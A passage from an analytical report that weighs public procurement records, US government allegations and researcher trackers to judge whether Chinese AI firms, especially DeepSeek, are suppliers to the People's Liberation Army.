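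These companies have little financial reason to compete for such work. The notices that list a price total $535.5 million over two years, less than SenseTime raised in its Hong Kong share offering. A $170,000 contract can matter a lot to a company with a few dozen employees, but it would make almost no difference to Tencent's finances.

The data could still miss several kinds of sale. CSET's initial keywords describe AI techniques and products, so the collection might leave out an ordinary contract for cloud storage from Alibaba or Tencent. Award notices list the winning company but need not list whose model or software it used, so a small contractor could build its product on a larger company's technology without the larger company appearing in the data. Subsidiaries that do not name their parent companies are also hard to trace, as iFlytek Digital shows.

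The most serious gap in the data is the absence of classified contracts, and McFaul and colleagues say the data almost certainly underestimate what the Chinese defence sector buys. A project like the one the White House memo attributed to Alibaba, support for operations against American targets, would be very unlikely to appear in a public notice. The purchasing records are therefore evidence against the idea that the major AI companies are regular, open suppliers to the PLA, but they provide very little evidence about secret work.

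### What the army asks for

Requests for proposals show what the army wants to buy before it awards a contract. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of these requests from the same two years, focusing on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

Many of the PLA's requests are for the kinds of products that the major AI companies make. It asked for facial recognition that works on people wearing masks and for storage for at least five million faces. It also asked for translation from Ukrainian and for systems built on large language models, including one to study the online activity of people it might want to influence. SenseTime and Megvii are known for facial recognition, and Zhipu for language models. But the requests do not name sellers, and the fact that a company makes a similar product does not show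 that it sold one to the army. Probasco and colleagues also could not tell whether the proposals led to working products that the army adopted.

The requests also help explain why the winners are so often small companies. Most requests had relatively small budgets, and the PLA often wanted delivery within three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues interpret many of them as trials or prototypes that let the PLA test several ideas cheaply and drop the ones that fail. Many required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which kept out the newest companies but would not have excluded Alibaba, Baidu or SenseTime.

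Small private suppliers were already common in 2020. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study, analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, drawn from more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence enterprises published in 2020. Co-author Ryan Fedasiuk said that 60 per cent of the 273 suppliers were private and the overwhelming majority quite small, according to the South China Morning Post. He took this as evidence that military-civil fusion was "paying real dividends", a stronger conclusion than other CSET researchers drew in 2025.

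That 60 per cent and the later study's 72 per cent measure different things, so comparing them cannot show whether private companies are taking over. The earlier figure is a share of all suppliers of AI equipment in a single year. The later one is the share of repeat winners that were nontraditional vendors, which leaves out companies that won only once. It also covers a broader range of purchases and counts companies as nontraditional if they merely do not report state ownership.

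### Links and sales

Other researchers keep trackers of Chinese organisations with military connections. A listing in one does not prove that an organisation has sold anything to the military, though newspapers and politicians can easily mistake it for proof. Tsinghua University, for example, has signed strategic cooperation agreements with two state-owned aerospace and missile groups. These link it to the defence industry but do not show that it sold anything. Its sales appear in CSET's data, which includes seven AI-related contracts that Tsinghua won, one of them for software that generates false targets for drones.

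The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) keeps the China Defence Universities Tracker, which rates the risk posed by more than 150 Chinese research institutions, using evidence such as their involvement in defence research. McFaul and colleagues compared its ratings with their own data. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low risk, and omitted the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which the tracker omitted, won three.

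A low rating is therefore poor evidence that a university does not work for the army. The comparison cannot show how often a high rating is wrong, because it includes only universities that won contracts. The tracker also covers research institutions rather than companies, so it cannot show whether Baidu or SenseTime is a supplier.

The Wire China tracks actual sales by Chinese partners of the American chip maker Nvidia. It counts a contract if the buyer is on the US Entity List, belongs to a sanctioned defence contractor, or has had its name removed from the official procurement data. A missing name generally means the buyer is a sensitive state-controlled body, which could be the army but also the police or an intelligence agency. The Entity List criterion is even looser. It would count a server sold to iFlytek, which the United States listed over surveillance in Xinjiang, even if the seller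 had never dealt with the PLA.

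## Does the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek make the company a supplier?

DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng founded the fund and controls both companies, which are legally separate but share owners and computing infrastructure. CyberScoop explains that High-Flyer designed its Firefly computing cluster to gain tiny speed advantages in trading, and that the same machines suited training AI models. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it said its reasoning models matched the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. It runs a chatbot on servers in China and publishes open-weight models that are mostly free to use. None of its known products is specifically military.

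The Chinese military almost certainly uses DeepSeek's models. But no known public document shows that the company sold the military a model, adapted one for it or ran one on its behalf. The US State Department says that DeepSeek has given the military more than access to its public models. That would probably make the company a military supplier, but the department has published no evidence.

### What American officials and lawmakers allege

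The most serious accusation came in June 2025 from a senior State Department official, who spoke to Reuters anonymously. According to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carries the Reuters report, the official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations that went beyond open access to its models. The official also said DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and was mentioned more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry.

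If DeepSeek knowingly provided those services, it is a military supplier. But the official named no institution, contract or date, and Reuters could not verify the procurement data. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that a department spokesperson repeated the accusation in nearly the same words in October 2025. That made it the department's stated position but gave outsiders no new details to check.

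The 150 references are weaker evidence than they sound, because a tender may mention DeepSeek only to require servers that can run its models. The money then goes to whoever builds the servers, as it would if the tender required servers that can run Linux, a free operating system.

In December 2025 nine chairmen of congressional committees and subcommittees asked the Pentagon to put DeepSeek and more than a dozen other companies on its Section 1260H list (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). Their case against DeepSeek was second-hand. They quoted the State Department official and then described how Chinese police use DeepSeek, which has no bearing on sales to the army. They took the police material from a study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, and cited it with the wrong author and date.

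A month later John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to the commerce secretary about the American chip maker Nvidia. Nvidia's records from 2024 show that its engineers helped DeepSeek train models more efficiently on the H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market and placed under US export controls in 2023. Moolenaar argued that the PLA benefited from this help because it later adopted DeepSeek's models. He acknowledged that when Nvidia gave the help, there was no public indication that DeepSeek was a military contractor.

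Nvidia's records concern help that DeepSeek received. Moolenaar relied largely on the Jamestown study for evidence of any help DeepSeek gave the army. He said the study's procurement records "confirm" that DeepSeek is aligned with the Communist Party. A tender can show that the army wants a model, but not whether the model's developers are loyal to the Party.

Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it would make no sense for the PLA to depend on American technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. The reply does not address the claim about DeepSeek, and it fits poorly with patent filings Reuters found from the previous two years. Academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and a group of defence-linked universities had cited Nvidia's A100 chip in 35 applications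 and Huawei's competing chips in 15.

The longer report on DeepSeek from the House Select Committee on the CCP, published in April 2025, is mostly about matters other than sales to the army. It accuses the company of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to China Mobile, a state-owned operator on the Pentagon's list. It also accuses DeepSeek of censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted chips. The committee's newsletter about the report, *The Select* (2025), adds that DeepSeek's tools had helped military research institutes write code, but the report itself does not document this.

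### Who gets paid

The PLA's purchasing notices are the best public evidence of how it uses DeepSeek. In the Jamestown study *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices the procurement platform posts each day, though the platform also carries non-AI contracts. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts.

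One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company eligible for classified projects and based in a coal-mining region of northern China. 100 Trust sells AI hardware based mainly on Huawei's processors, and its defence contracts appear to be worth tens of millions of renminbi (10 million renminbi is about $1.4 million). Under such a contract, the PLA pays 100 Trust for the machines and 100 Trust has to source the chips, but neither has to pay DeepSeek, whose weights are free, or tell it about the contract. In their discussion of these purchases, Cheung and Lau identify no payment to DeepSeek and no work by its staff.

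100 Trust is clearly a military supplier. On this evidence, even Huawei is closer to being one than DeepSeek is, because someone has to buy Huawei's chips. Huawei may not know where each chip ends up, however, and it declined to comment to Reuters on military use.

Other examples follow the same pattern. A Chinese defence contractor claims to have provided the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing intelligence from public sources. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) concluded from this that the PLA was likely using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but warned that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a military vehicle running on DeepSeek in February 2025. DeepSeek's models had drawn wide attention only weeks earlier, so Norinco probably used a public version, although DeepSeek could have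 helped to install it.

PLA researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Those at the National University of Defense Technology value the models' efficiency, which could let them run on equipment with limited power and unreliable communications. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy object that R1, DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, is too large for small unmanned platforms. They also say that V3, another DeepSeek model, sometimes produces risky tactical output, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Other defence researchers complain about small test samples and results they cannot reliably reproduce. They all write like outsiders testing a product on their own, as one would expect if the army had simply downloaded it, but academics may not know what help operational units receive.

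Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee cited newer notices in a joint report of November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes these:

| Date | Models named | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for a military office network, with local adaptation |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
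| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax | Software and AI agents on an internal network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range supporting "intelligent attack" |

These notices record requests, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. If a network has no internet access, DeepSeek cannot host the model remotely or collect users' data, though its engineers could still install it on site. The July request was for "DeepSeek or Qwen", and a buyer that will accept either model has probably not made a special arrangement with either developer.

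### Use without the developer's help

PLA researchers have done much the same with an American model. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. According to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), the researchers built it by further training an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on 100,000 military dialogue records. Two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker separately used Llama 2 to work on electronic warfare.

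Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised. But it had little means of enforcing the ban once the weights were public, so Chinese military researchers could use Llama without its permission. Within days of the ChatBIT report, Meta was letting US military contractors use the model (Fortune, 2024). A download alone would not show whether Meta had permitted the military use.

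In the House investigation, Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said that they had neither paid a Chinese model developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. A Chinese defence contractor can likewise adapt Qwen for the PLA without a contract with Alibaba, which develops the models.

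Military use of a downloadable model is therefore almost no evidence of what its developer has done. By late 2025 DeepSeek must have known that the army was using its models, since Communist Party officials had publicly praised Norinco's vehicle. It kept publishing them, but that alone does not make it a military supplier.

### Why DeepSeek may differ from Meta

A PLA unit that wants more than DeepSeek's public models can ask the company for engineers, a custom version, hosting or user data, whereas a unit using Llama can't expect such help from Meta. DeepSeek would find it hard to refuse, given the National Intelligence Law and the informal pressure that Chinese officials can apply, and it may not want to. Little of this help would appear in a public tender. The State Department's accusation is about this kind of help, so the fact that anyone can download the models does not refute it.

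Moolenaar goes further, writing that military-civil fusion "erases the line between civilian and military development". An American exporter deciding whether to sell a chip may be prudent to assume this. But the claim applies equally to every technology company in China, so it does not show what DeepSeek itself has done.

The evidence about Zhipu is more specific. The two House committees reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

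The bureau had an obvious reason to be interested, since the US standards agency NIST identified a Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The visits suggest more about the company's involvement than a tender does, because a company normally knows who comes to its offices. Still, the visitors may only have watched a demonstration. The committees' classified annex may contain more information. No comparable evidence about DeepSeek is public.

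A contract between DeepSeek and a PLA unit would show that the company is a supplier, as would a payment from a defence contractor for work on a military project. Without either, the best evidence would be DeepSeek employees supporting a system at a military site, or an army model built from one that DeepSeek had never released. A customised model would not be enough, since the ChatBIT researchers customised Llama themselves. The "technology services" in the State Department's accusation could be ordinary access to models on DeepSeek's own servers. That would count as supply if DeepSeek knew who the customer was, but a research institute could open an account without mentioning the army.

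### DeepSeek's silence and its status on US lists

DeepSeek is not known to have answered the accusation publicly. It did not respond when Reuters asked about military use in October 2025. It also did not respond to requests for comment in January and October 2026, although reporters gave it little time in both cases. Unlike Meta, it has not publicly disowned military use of its models.

The Chinese government has replied only in general terms. A foreign ministry spokesperson in October and the Chinese embassy in Washington in January 2026 both objected to the United States "overstretching" the concept of national security, but neither said whether DeepSeek works for the PLA.

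As of December 2026, DeepSeek does not appear to be on the Entity List, the Section 1260H list or the NS-CMIC list. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel from several US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. DeepSeek's absence from that list therefore does not show that officials cleared it. The panel's approval does not prove that DeepSeek supplies the military either, because conduct such as evading chip controls could also justify an entry.

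A Department of Homeland Security order from late July 2026, made public in October, bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already use. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the department's concerns include the location of DeepSeek's servers in China and the Chinese authorities' potential access to sensitive American data. These concerns would apply even if DeepSeek had never dealt with the PLA.
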